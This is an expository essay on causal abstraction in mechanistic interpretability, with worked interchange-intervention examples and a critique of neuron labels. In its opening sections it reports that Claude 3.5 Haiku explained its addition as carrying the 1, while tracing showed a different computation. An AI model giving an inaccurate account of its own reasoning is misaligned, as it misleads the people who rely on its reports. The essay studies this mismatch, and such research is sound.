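# Behavioural narratives and mechanistic explanations of neural networks: how causal abstraction tells them apart

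## What separates a story about behaviour from an account of mechanism

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, using numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Its inputs and outputs are easy to record, but many different procedures could connect them, so a plausible description can easily describe a procedure the network does not use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inner workings of trained networks, therefore look for explanations that experiments on those workings could refute. Causal abstraction is a formal criterion for such explanations. Roughly, a simple model explains a network only if changes to the simple model and matching changes to the network have matching effects.

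An explanation can fit a model's output without describing how the model produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, their employer. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The researchers also traced the computation that led to the 95 and found that the model had used a different method.

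### What the tracing found

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one token at a time. It processes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token position, and later layers compute their activations from earlier ones. In a transformer, the type of network behind Claude, attention layers move information between positions, while other layers process each position separately with units called neurons.

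One neuron is usually involved in many unrelated computations, so an observer can learn little from its value. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem by training a "replacement model", which approximates the original network's activations with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 6.

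For 36 + 59, two chains of features ran in parallel. One estimated the sum roughly, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 feeding a feature for a sum near 92. The other handled only the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which works like an entry in a memorised addition table, feeding a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together the two chains gave 95. The researchers repeated the tracing on the conversation in which Claude gave its explanation and found the same set of features, and nothing in their account corresponds to a carried 1.

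They think the mismatch arises because the model learned to produce explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learned to add through whatever internal mechanism training happened to build. Claude's reply soundly proves that 36 + 59 is 95, but it appears to be wrong as a description of how Claude computed the sum.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the tracing gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. The replacement model copies the original imperfectly, and the differences go into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, without explaining them. So the researchers treat their diagrams as hypotheses about Claude and test them with experiments on Claude itself. Even then, they write, there is almost always "more to the mechanism than the narratives"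 they offer. The evidence for the two chains therefore seems stronger than the evidence that no third process, perhaps one that uses a carry, runs alongside them.

### Two accounts of one sum

We can express the rival accounts as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. We write $a$ and $b$ for the two numbers, $a_1$ and $b_1$ for their last digits, and $a_{10}$ and $b_{10}$ for their tens digits.

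- **Carrying:** the ones sum is $s = a_1 + b_1$. The carry $c$ is 1 if $s \geq 10$ and 0 otherwise. The answer is $10(a_{10} + b_{10} + c) + (s - 10c)$.
- **Two paths** (a simplified version of what the researchers traced): the rough sum $m$ is approximately $a + b$. The last digit $d$ is the last digit of $a_1 + b_1$. The answer is the number nearest to $m$ that ends in $d$.

These models give the same answer to every problem as long as $m$ differs from the true sum by less than 5. Checking the network's answers for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 would therefore not show which model it resembles.

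An intervention can show whether the network carries or uses two paths. Intervening means overwriting some of the network's activations partway through a run and letting the rest of the computation proceed. Suppose an experimenter replaces the internal state for "6 plus 9" with the state for "1 plus 2" and changes nothing else. If the network carries, the ones now sum to 3 and there is nothing to carry, so the answer is 83. If it uses two paths, the rough sum stays near 92 and the ones digit becomes 3, so the answer is 93.

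Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar swap on a feature for "6 plus 9", which is also active when Claude predicts the year in certain academic citations. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the network in effect adds 36 to 1959 and gets 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction moved to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature controls the last digit. But an intervention tests an account against a rival only where the two predict different results. This swap is therefore no evidence about carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1 and the school method would give 1998 too.

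A *behavioural narrative* is an account of a model's thought process whose only support is its fit with inputs and outputs. A *mechanistic explanation* is an account of which internal states cause the output and how, so it predicts what happens when somebody changes those states. Claude's reply about carrying is a behavioural narrative. Someone could turn it into a mechanistic explanation by pointing to the activations that supposedly hold the carry and predicting that changing it from 1 to 0 would turn 95 into 85. If the tracing is right, that explanation would be false, but it would still be mechanistic, and a short experiment might disprove it.

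Whether an account describes behaviour or mechanism does not depend on how technical its vocabulary is. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "re-description fallacy" for trying to settle questions about what a model does by saying that it multiplies matrices or predicts the next token. Such statements are true of every language model on every input. They argue that even a complete mathematical description of the network would not by itself explain its behaviour in a specific context. A mechanistic explanation also doesn't have to describe single neurons, and one in terms of carried digits is equally eligible. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists find mechanisms at the level of organs, cells and molecules, and that no single level has a special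 claim to the word.

A narrative can also turn out to be true. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the obvious story is that it first works out the state and then the capital. From the output alone this is a guess, since the network might have memorised the phrase. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento". The story was right but incomplete, because they also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips the state.

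In their study of rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for candidate rhyme words that were active before the second line began. They had started with the hypothesis that the network, which writes one word at a time, improvises its rhymes. When they injected features for a different word into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in that word 70% of the time. They found these planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, so improvisation may still explain some of the others.

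Williams and colleagues have a point when they object to drawing too sharp a line between behaviour and mechanism. Behaviour is where the search for a mechanism starts, and the pattern of a system's errors can favour one hypothesis over another. For example, a network that adds by carrying but sometimes drops the carry would give answers that are ten too low, and only on sums that need a carry. A network whose rough sum is inaccurate would give answers that are ten too high or ten too low, whether or not the sum needs a carry. The definitions above allow behaviour to count as evidence, and an account remains a narrative only while its fit with behaviour is the only evidence for it.

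### Why intervention is the test

The idea that explanation is tied to intervention comes from the philosophy of science. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, holds that to explain something is to supply information that answers "what if things had been different" questions about it. His example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire,

$$E = \frac{1}{2\pi\varepsilon_0}\,\frac{\lambda}{r},$$

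where $\lambda$ is the charge per unit of length, $r$ the distance from the wire and $\varepsilon_0$ a constant. The formula gives the field that the wire actually has. It also gives the field that the wire would have with twice the charge, or at half the distance, and the law behind it covers a wire that somebody has bent into a coil. The metal appears nowhere in it, so copper or iron makes no difference. Woodward takes information of this sort to be both necessary and sufficient for a successful explanation.

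Correlation is not enough to make a behavioural narrative an account of mechanism. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but changing its reading would not prevent the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Woodward makes a related point with the coins in his pocket. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, and it stays true whatever the weather does, but a penny does not become a dime when he puts it in. A behavioural narrative could likewise be correct about every case so far and yet might not hold once the system is changed.

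Woodward requires an intervention that tests whether $X$ causes $Y$ to be the only source of the change in $X$, to affect $Y$ only through $X$, and to be uncorrelated with the other causes of $Y$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls this a "surgical" change and shows what goes wrong without it. Patients may recover because the act of giving them a drug has a placebo effect, even though the drug itself does nothing.

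Experiments on networks run a similar risk, because an edit that pushes activations to values they never normally take might change the output through general damage. Lindsey and colleagues had to inject some features at six times their natural strength to make Claude produce a synonym where the prompt called for an antonym. Damage is an unlikely explanation here because the output was a suitable synonym in each of the three languages they tried, which is much stronger evidence than a worse answer would have been.

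Philosophers have objected that this theory is circular, because an intervention is a cause. Woodward accepts that he cannot define causation in non-causal terms. He replies that experimenters can know they have intervened on $X$ without already knowing whether $X$ causes $Y$, although they must assume other causal facts. This requirement is easy to meet for neural networks, because researchers can inspect every weight and know exactly which numbers they have overwritten.

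The interventionist view also requires more than showing that an activation *contains* the information an account mentions. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a "probe", to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and reading the word from the ripples. Good enough equipment might recover the word, but the pond makes no use of it. On the view they adopt, an activation represents something only if it carries information about it, influences the model's behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and can misrepresent it. A probe tests only whether the information is present, so establishing its influence on behaviour requires an intervention.

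### What a narrative is still good for

People who believe that Claude carries the 1 will correctly predict its answer to most two-digit sums. For everyday use that may be all they need, and producing a narrative takes much less work than tracing a computation. But the narrative's predictions can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Millière and Buckner recount a 2023 study in which GPT-3, an earlier language model, performed about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether the reader can follow a character's false belief. Those results fitted the narrative that the model keeps track of what people believe. Another researcher then made minor changes to the stories that left the required inference the same, and performance dropped significantly.

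Narratives also help people to understand. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that explanations of AI predictions should take narrative form, meaning connected, fluent and varied prose that links causes to effects. They use "narrative" to describe the form of a text, whereas a behavioural narrative is defined by the evidence behind it and could be a dry list. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a test by Martens and colleagues in which general users saw two standard kinds of technical explanation, with and without a story written by a language model. Users found the stories more convincing in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for the other kind. With SHAP, their objective understanding of the AI model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly.

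SHAP gives each input a score for how much it moved a model's prediction, and Cedro and Martens show such scores rewritten as a story. In their example, a model rates a 22-year-old loan applicant as a good credit risk. The requested sum of 3,632 euros scores +0.13, towards bad risk; the applicant's age scores −0.12, towards good; and three smaller scores also point towards good. In the narrative version, the model "starts by looking at" the sum, the age then acts as a counterweight, and renting "further softens" the concern. The narrative is easier to follow than the list of scores, but it adds a sequence. SHAP scores have no order in time, and they don't indicate that the model considered the loan before the age.

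Measures of how good the prose is will not catch an addition of this kind. Cedro and Martens found that standard text metrics can rate an empty tautology as highly as a real explanation, or higher, and they propose seven better ones. One of them rests on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. They shuffle the sentences of an explanation and compute

$$\frac{\text{perplexity when shuffled} - \text{perplexity in order}}{\text{perplexity in order}},$$

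which should be high for a connected story and low for a list. It is a sensible measure of whether a text hangs together. Its only input is the text, so Claude's account of carrying the 1 would get the same score whether or not Claude carries.

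## The causal abstraction criterion, worked through on a small network

To find out whether Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1, a researcher has to compare that explanation with the network's internal states as well as its answers. Causal abstraction does this by comparing two causal models. The network is the *low-level model*. Its variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and its rules are the arithmetic that computes each activation and output from earlier variables. The proposed explanation, written as a few variables with a rule for each, is the *high-level model*. The criterion defines when the high-level model is a correct simplification of the low-level model.

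Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example network with thirteen variables, which is small enough to check by hand, unlike a language model. They chose its weights, the fixed numbers that multiply its activations, so that the network follows a known procedure.

### A network that compares two pairs

The network solves a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and no if they match within only one. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task, but pigeons so far have not.

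Here each object is a 0 or a 1, so an input is a list of four digits and there are 16 possible inputs. In (1,1,0,1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the correct answer is no.

The obvious method is to compare the two objects within each pair and then compare the results. We write $[\ldots]$ for a quantity that is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. As a causal model, the method is

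$$B_1=[A_1=A_2],\qquad B_2=[A_3=A_4],\qquad C=[B_1=B_2],$$

where $A_1$ to $A_4$ are the four digits and $C=1$ means yes. We will call this the pairwise model.

The network has four inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$, one output $y$, and two hidden layers of four units each in between. The first hidden layer computes the differences within each pair and replaces negative numbers with 0:

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,x_2-x_1),$$
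$$h_3=\max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\max(0,x_4-x_3).$$

If the first pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. The sum $p=h_1+h_2$ is therefore 0 for a matching first pair and 1 for a differing one, and $q=h_3+h_4$ does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer and the output are

$$g_1=\max(0,p-q),\quad g_2=\max(0,q-p),\quad g_3=p,\quad g_4=q,$$
$$y=\max(0,\;g_1+g_2-0.99\,g_3-0.99\,g_4).$$

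An output of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no. If both pairs match, every term is 0 and the answer is yes. If only one matches, $y=1-0.99=0.01$ and the answer is no. If neither matches, the sum is $-1.98$, which the last step replaces with 0, so the answer is yes.

At least one text version of the paper gives the last two weights as 0.99, without the minus signs. With those weights, $y$ would be 1.98 when neither pair matches, which is the wrong answer on 4 of the 16 inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of the network with a formula that subtracts the corresponding terms.

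For single digits, the network would also work with both of those weights at 0. They matter in the larger version, where each object is a pair of arbitrary numbers and the objects in one pair can differ by more than those in the other. With $p=0.7$ and $q=1.2$, neither pair of objects matches, so the answer should be yes, but the network would answer no if it used only $g_1+g_2=0.5$. Subtracting $0.99\times1.9$ brings the total below 0, and the network correctly answers yes.

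### Exact transformation

The criterion's core requirement is that two procedures give the same result. In the first, an experimenter changes the network, runs it, and translates the resulting activations into high-level terms. In the second, the experimenter translates the change into high-level terms, applies it to the high-level model, and runs that model.

Let $\mathrm{Run}(M)$ be the values that all the variables of a model $M$ take when it runs, and let $M_i$ be the model after an intervention $i$. We write $L$ for the low-level model and $H$ for the high-level one. Two translations connect them: $\tau$ turns a full set of low-level values into high-level values, and $\omega$ turns a low-level intervention into a high-level one. $H$ is an *exact transformation* of $L$ if

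$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate. Giving the network an input counts as an intervention too, since it sets the input variables.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues introduced this definition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). They worked with systems that include chance, so their version equates probability distributions. A network with fixed weights gives one result for each input, and Geiger and colleagues use a version without probabilities, as above.

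An example from medicine shows how the equation can fail. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some trials found that raising it increased heart disease and others found that raising it reduced heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects. As Rubenstein and colleagues explain, a diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL have the same effect on total cholesterol, so a high-level model with that one variable must predict the same outcome for both, even though the effects on patients' hearts differ. Changing the rule that links total cholesterol to heart disease could not fix the model, because the problem is the choice of variable.

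$\omega$ must also meet two conditions. Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that every change in the small model is one that someone could make to the real system. And if one low-level intervention includes everything another does, its translation must include everything the other's translation does.

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that this definition is still too permissive, and show that it can relate models they consider significantly different. One reason is that a convenient probability distribution can hide a difference between the models. The other is that $\omega$ is chosen separately from $\tau$, so someone could pair interventions in a way that hides a mismatch.

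*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates a rule that makes $\tau$, the map from low-level to high-level states, determine $\omega$, the map from low-level to high-level interventions. An intervention that fixes some of the low-level variables leaves a set of possible low-level states. It translates to a high-level intervention only if $\tau$ maps that set to exactly the set of states that the high-level intervention leaves possible. Once someone has chosen how to read the network's activations, they therefore cannot separately choose what an intervention on those activations means.

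### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern expect a still narrower definition, *constructive abstraction*, to be the most useful in practice. In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, the groups don't overlap, and each high-level variable's value depends only on its group. The equation must hold for every possible intervention on the high-level variables.

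To claim a constructive abstraction, a researcher has to supply an *alignment map*, which assigns each high-level variable a part of the network and a way to read the variable's value from that part. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that these separate readings determine $\tau$, which in turn determines $\omega$. The whole hypothesis therefore consists of the alignment map and the high-level model. For the small network, Geiger, Harding and Icard propose the following map.

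| High-level variable | Part of the network | How to read its value |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2, A_3, A_4$ | $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ | The same digit |
| $B_1$ (first pair matches) | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| $B_2$ (second pair matches) | $h_3$ and $h_4$ | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| $C$ (the answer) | $y$ | 1 if $y\leq 0$, otherwise 0 |
| None | $g_1, g_2, g_3, g_4$ | Ignored |

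An intervention on only part of a group of variables usually corresponds to no intervention in the high-level model. Beckers and Halpern describe an election in which 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and the high-level model records only how many people in each group vote for a proposal. Fixing all 33 votes in a group sets its total, but if only one vote is fixed, the total still depends on the other 32. In the network, setting $h_1$ to 0 likewise does not determine $B_1$, since $h_2$ may be 0 or 1. Setting $B_1$ requires overwriting both units.

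Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment map can be broken down into three kinds of simplification, and the map for the small network uses all three. Ignoring the second hidden layer reduces the number of variables from thirteen to nine. Merging $h_1$ with $h_2$, and $h_3$ with $h_4$, leaves seven, the same number as in the pairwise model. The final step merges values. When the digits in the first pair differ, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are either (1,0) or (0,1), depending on which digit is larger, and the map converts both to "different".

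The pairwise model therefore leaves out which digit of a differing pair is larger, even though the network's activations contain that information. This doesn't make the model wrong, because later layers use only the sums $p$ and $q$, which are the same either way. An abstraction can leave out any detail that doesn't affect the variables it keeps.

### Interchange interventions

Reading $B_1$ as "1 if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal" can make the pairwise model disagree with the network. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on (0,0,0,0) and overwrites both $h_1$ and $h_2$ with 1. The two units are equal, so $B_1$ is 1, meaning that the first pair matches, and the pairwise model predicts yes. But $p$ is now 2, so $y=2-1.98=0.02$ and the network's answer is no.

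No input could have produced that state, because $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$ cannot both be positive, so at least one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is always 0. The mismatch is therefore not evidence about how the network handles real inputs. Geiger and colleagues exclude such cases by allowing a map to leave some values without a reading. For hidden units, they define the map only on values that some input produces. Beckers and Halpern, by contrast, require a reading for every value.

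An *interchange intervention* stays within these limits because it takes its values from a real run. The experimenter picks a group of units and two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. They run the network on the source and record the values of those units, then run it on the base while holding the units at the recorded values. They do the same with the matching variable in the high-level model, then compare the network's output on the base with the high-level model's.

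Take (1,1,0,1) as the base and (1,0,0,0) as the source, and swap $h_1$ and $h_2$.

- On the base alone, the first hidden layer is (0,0,0,1), so $p=0$ and $q=1$. The output is 0.01, which means no.
- On the source alone, the first hidden layer is (1,0,0,0), so $p=1$ and $q=0$. The output is again 0.01, which means no.
- On the base with the source's $h_1$ and $h_2$, the first hidden layer is (1,0,0,1), so $p=1$ and $q=1$. The second hidden layer is (0,0,1,1), the sum is $-1.98$, and the output is 0, which means yes.

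In the pairwise model, the base has $B_1=1$ and $B_2=0$, so its answer is no. The source has $B_1=0$. Putting that value into the base run gives $B_1=0$ and $B_2=0$, which are equal, so the model predicts yes, which matches the network's output.

Both ordinary runs ended in no, so the yes can't be a copy of either answer. It comes from combining the source's first pair with the base's second pair, and the digits differ within each. The base's first two digits are still 1 and 1 during this run, but $h_1$ and $h_2$ hold the values for a differing pair, and the output changes accordingly. Geiger, Harding and Icard, like Millière and Buckner, hold that an internal state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it, and here the swap has made $h_1$ and $h_2$ misrepresent the base's first pair as differing.

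One agreement is weak evidence, but 16 bases and 16 sources give only 256 such interchanges, and a short argument covers them all. In every source, $h_1$ and $h_2$ add up to $p$, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs. The base's second pair determines $q$ in the same way. The output depends only on whether $p$ and $q$ are equal, and is yes exactly when they are. So after the swap, the network answers yes exactly when the source's first pair and the base's second pair both match or both differ, as the pairwise model predicts.

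The same argument works for swapping $h_3$ and $h_4$, and for the 4,096 cases in which one source supplies $h_1$ and $h_2$ and another supplies $h_3$ and $h_4$. Geiger and colleagues provide code that checks every interchange in their larger network, which handles three shapes and so has 81 inputs. Of these interchanges, 531,441 use two sources.

### Scoring an account that is only partly right

Networks that learn from data are less tidy. They often spread a variable across many units, so that researchers have to rotate a layer's coordinates to find it, and they rarely satisfy the equation perfectly. Researchers therefore report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchanges after which the network's output is the one the high-level model predicts:

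$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{\text{interchanges with matching outputs}}{\text{interchanges performed}}.$$

This measure is looser than the equation in that it compares only outputs, while the equation compares every high-level variable. It is also an average, so the score depends on how the researcher chooses and weights the interchanges.

Averaging can hide a rare failure. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) proposes a stricter measure, the largest gap between the two models over all the low-level interventions. A model that is wrong once in a million interchanges would have an almost perfect IIA but could have a large error on the stricter measure. Geiger and colleagues hold that the right measure depends on the situation, and that for safety reasons some kinds of input may need a perfectly faithful explanation.

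A high score also means more when the output has many possible values, because many matches on a yes-or-no task will happen by luck. The Stanford AI Lab blog explains interchange interventions with a network that adds three numbers, where the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. For the input (1,3,5), the first two add up to 4 and the answer is 9. For (4,5,6), they add up to 9 and the answer is 15. If an experimenter puts the second run's intermediate state into the first run, the hypothesis predicts $9+5=14$. Neither input sums to 14, so that output would be fairly specific evidence for the hypothesis.

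### A rival story with the same answers

Now suppose somebody explains the small network differently: "It compares the first digit with the third and the second with the fourth, and then checks whether the two results agree." As a causal model, this is

$$D_1=[A_1=A_3],\qquad D_2=[A_2=A_4],\qquad C=[D_1=D_2].$$

Geiger, Harding and Icard do not discuss this rival. We worked out the counts below ourselves, and readers can check them by hand.

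The rival gives the correct answer on all 16 inputs. For (0,0,0,0), both models answer yes. Changing any one digit reverses exactly one of the first two comparisons in either model, and so reverses the answer. Both models therefore answer yes when the number of 1s is even and no when it is odd. Someone who saw only the network's answers to these inputs could not tell which model correctly described its computation.

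The interchange from (1,0,0,0) into (1,1,0,1) distinguishes the two explanations. Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ stand for the rival's first variable, $D_1$. The source's first and third digits are 1 and 0, so $D_1=0$. The base's second and fourth digits are both 1, so $D_2=1$. Because $D_1$ and $D_2$ disagree, the rival predicts no, but the network outputs yes.

We can count how often this happens. Write $b_1$ to $b_4$ for the digits of the base and $s_1$ to $s_4$ for those of the source. After the swap, the network's answer is yes when $s_1+s_2+b_3+b_4$ is even. The rival predicts yes when $s_1+s_3+b_2+b_4$ is even. The two agree exactly when

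$$s_2+s_3+b_2+b_3$$

is even, which is true of half of all combinations.

| Account | Correct answers, unmodified network | Matching interchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise model | 16 of 16 | 256 of 256 |
| Rival | 16 of 16 | 128 of 256 |

The rival's IIA of 50% is no better than that of an account that always predicts yes, because exactly half of the interchanges end in yes. The pairwise model also correctly predicts all 128 cases that the rival gets right, so none of them favours the rival.

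The experimenter would have missed the problem by testing only inputs whose second and third digits are equal. There are eight such inputs, which give 64 interchanges, and the rival would match all 64. Lindsey and colleagues' swap on the *Polymer* citation had the same weakness when used as a test of carrying, because both accounts of the addition predicted the same year.

Two ordinary runs show that no hidden units encode the rival's $D_1$, whether $h_1$ and $h_2$ or any others. On (0,0,0,0), all four units in the first hidden layer are 0. On (1,1,0,0), both pairs still match, so all four are 0 again. But $D_1$ should be 1 for the first input, where the first and third digits are equal, and 0 for the second, where they are not. No function of the first layer's activations, however complicated, can give different values for these two inputs. The second hidden layer can't contain $D_1$ either,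 because the network computes it entirely from the first.

Geiger and colleagues explain in general terms that causal abstraction does not hold for an alignment if two inputs produce the same values in a group of units but require different values of the high-level variable. In the small network, the first hidden layer takes nine different states across the 16 inputs, and only the four inputs in which both pairs differ produce a state that no other input produces. For the other 12, the layer's state does not determine $D_1$.

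The argument works because the first layer loses information. If layers lose almost none and alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, a theorem implies that nearly any algorithm with the right outputs fits the network.

The rival would be the right explanation of a slightly different network. Swapping the input connections for the second and third digits would make the first hidden layer compare the first digit with the third and the second with the fourth. The new network would give the same 16 answers, but the scores would reverse, with 256 matches for the rival and 128 for the pairwise model.

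Testing a wider range of inputs could distinguish these two accounts. If the inputs were drawn from three shapes instead of two digits, one input could be a triangle and a square followed by a triangle and a pentagon. Neither pair matches, so the correct answer is yes. The rival account predicts no, because it compares triangle with triangle, which match, and square with pentagon, which don't. The two accounts are tied partly because only 0s and 1s were tested. But a third account, in which the network has memorised the right answer to every input, would still fit the behaviour however many shapes there were.

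### Behaviour as the limiting case

A purely behavioural claim also fits the definition of causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues point out that a causal model whose inputs connect directly to its output can represent any input-output behaviour. For the small network, that model is a table with 16 rows, or equivalently the rule "yes if the number of 1s is even".

The alignment map for this model matches inputs with inputs and the output with the output, and ignores all eight hidden units, so setting the inputs is the only informative intervention left. The equation for exact transformation then requires only that the network and the table give the same answer to each input, which is the ordinary meaning of accuracy. The claim is still causal in a limited sense, because it implies what the answer would be if the input were different, but it implies nothing about what would happen if an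 experimenter changed a hidden unit.

If the base and the source of an interchange are the same input, the swap replaces the units' values with the values they already had, and the network runs as usual. IIA on these swaps alone therefore equals input-output accuracy. In the worked example, 16 of the 256 interchanges are of this kind, and the rival necessarily matches all of them because its answers are correct. It matches 112 of the 240 interchanges between different inputs.

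Some explanation methods look more informative than a table of inputs and outputs but have no more support. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. The simple model might be a decision tree, whose branches look like steps in a chain of reasoning. But the tree is judged only by how well its outputs agree with the network's, so the test treats it as an input and an output with no steps between them. LIME's developers count it as an advantage that two networks with the same behaviour get the same explanation, whatever their internal structure. The original small network and the rewired one would therefore share an explanation that could describe the procedure of at most one of them. Geiger and colleagues conclude that, without further grounding in causal abstraction, such methods reveal nothing meaningful about the causal structure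 between input and output.

The same is true of Claude's account of how it adds 36 and 59. The account mentions a ones sum and a carry, which look like intermediate variables, but it has no alignment map. Checking it against Claude's answers tests only the two-variable model in which a pair of numbers causes a total.

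## Turning an explanation in words into a claim that can fail

Most explanations of neural networks start out as a sentence or two of ordinary English, like Claude's account of carrying the 1. An experimenter can't test such an explanation until someone fills in what it leaves out.

### What a testable sentence must supply

A testable claim has five parts. The table lists them for the claim "Claude carries the 1". The location is invented because Lindsey and colleagues found no carry step.

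| Part | For "Claude carries the 1" |
|---|---|
| Variables | The ones sum and the carry |
| Possible values | 0 to 18 for the ones sum, 0 or 1 for the carry |
| Rules | The carry is 1 if the ones sum is at least 10, and a carry of 1 adds ten to the answer |
| Location | A particular group of activations at layer 10, at the last token before the answer |
| Inputs | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written as "36 + 59 =" |

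People often leave out the location and the inputs, and either omission lets a defender avoid refutation. If a swap at layer 10 fails, the defender can suggest that the carry is at layer 12. If the claim fails on three-digit numbers, the defender can reply that it was only about smaller ones. Both replies may be right, but each is a new claim that needs its own test.

The rules also have to cover what sets a variable and how the variable affects the output. "This neuron responds to years" covers only what sets it. It predicts when the neuron will be active, but not how the output would change if somebody changed the neuron's activation.

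### One sentence, three causal models

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it made no mistakes. A possible explanation is that the model adds two of the numbers first and then the third, but this doesn't specify which two.

The numbers are $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the intermediate sum is $P$. The sentence could describe any of three causal models, all of which give the right answer for all 1,000 possible inputs. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on the base input 1 + 2 + 3, but replaces the activations that supposedly hold $P$ with those from the source input 4 + 6 + 9.

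| What the sentence could mean | $P$ from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| $P=x+y$, answer $P+z$ | 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| $P=y+z$, answer $x+P$ | 15 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| $P=x+z$, answer $P+y$ | 13 | 13 + 2 = 15 |

This swap distinguishes all three models, but not every swap would. For example, with 4 + 6 + 6 as the source, the models that start with $x+y$ and $y+z$ both predict 13.

When Pîslar and colleagues ran such swaps, the results varied by layer. Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it held only the total. Between those layers, the model that starts with $x+y$ did better than the other two, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the third number cannot affect how it processes the second. Even that model was only partly accurate. The original sentence is therefore roughly right about the middle layers, for one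 choice of the two numbers, and wrong about the early and late ones.

### Labels for single neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI researchers Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations of this kind for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), GPT-4 received some text along with a neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what made the neuron fire, such as "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s".

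GPT-4 also helped to score the labels by predicting, from only a label and some text, how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones, so perfect predictions would score 1.

A label of this kind specifies the location exactly, because it belongs to one neuron, and gives a rough rule for what makes that neuron fire. But it doesn't specify what the neuron does to the output or which inputs the claim covers. In OpenAI's summary, Leike, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that they had explained the neurons' behaviour without attempting to explain the mechanisms behind it, and that even high-scoring labels might do very poorly on unfamiliar text because they were "simply describing a correlation".

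In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) turned each label into two claims that could fail. The observational claim is that the neuron fires on all the text the label describes and no other text. The interventional claim is that the concept the label names affects the model's output through that neuron.

To test the observational claim, the researchers sampled 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all labels. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and wrote sentences containing them. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the label. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the text that fitted its label, and only 50% of the text that made it fire fitted the label. For example,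 a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on a sentence about Thursday but fired on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The labels still carried some information. Their average F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels assigned to neurons at random. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 had written the labels largely from the neurons' strongest responses.

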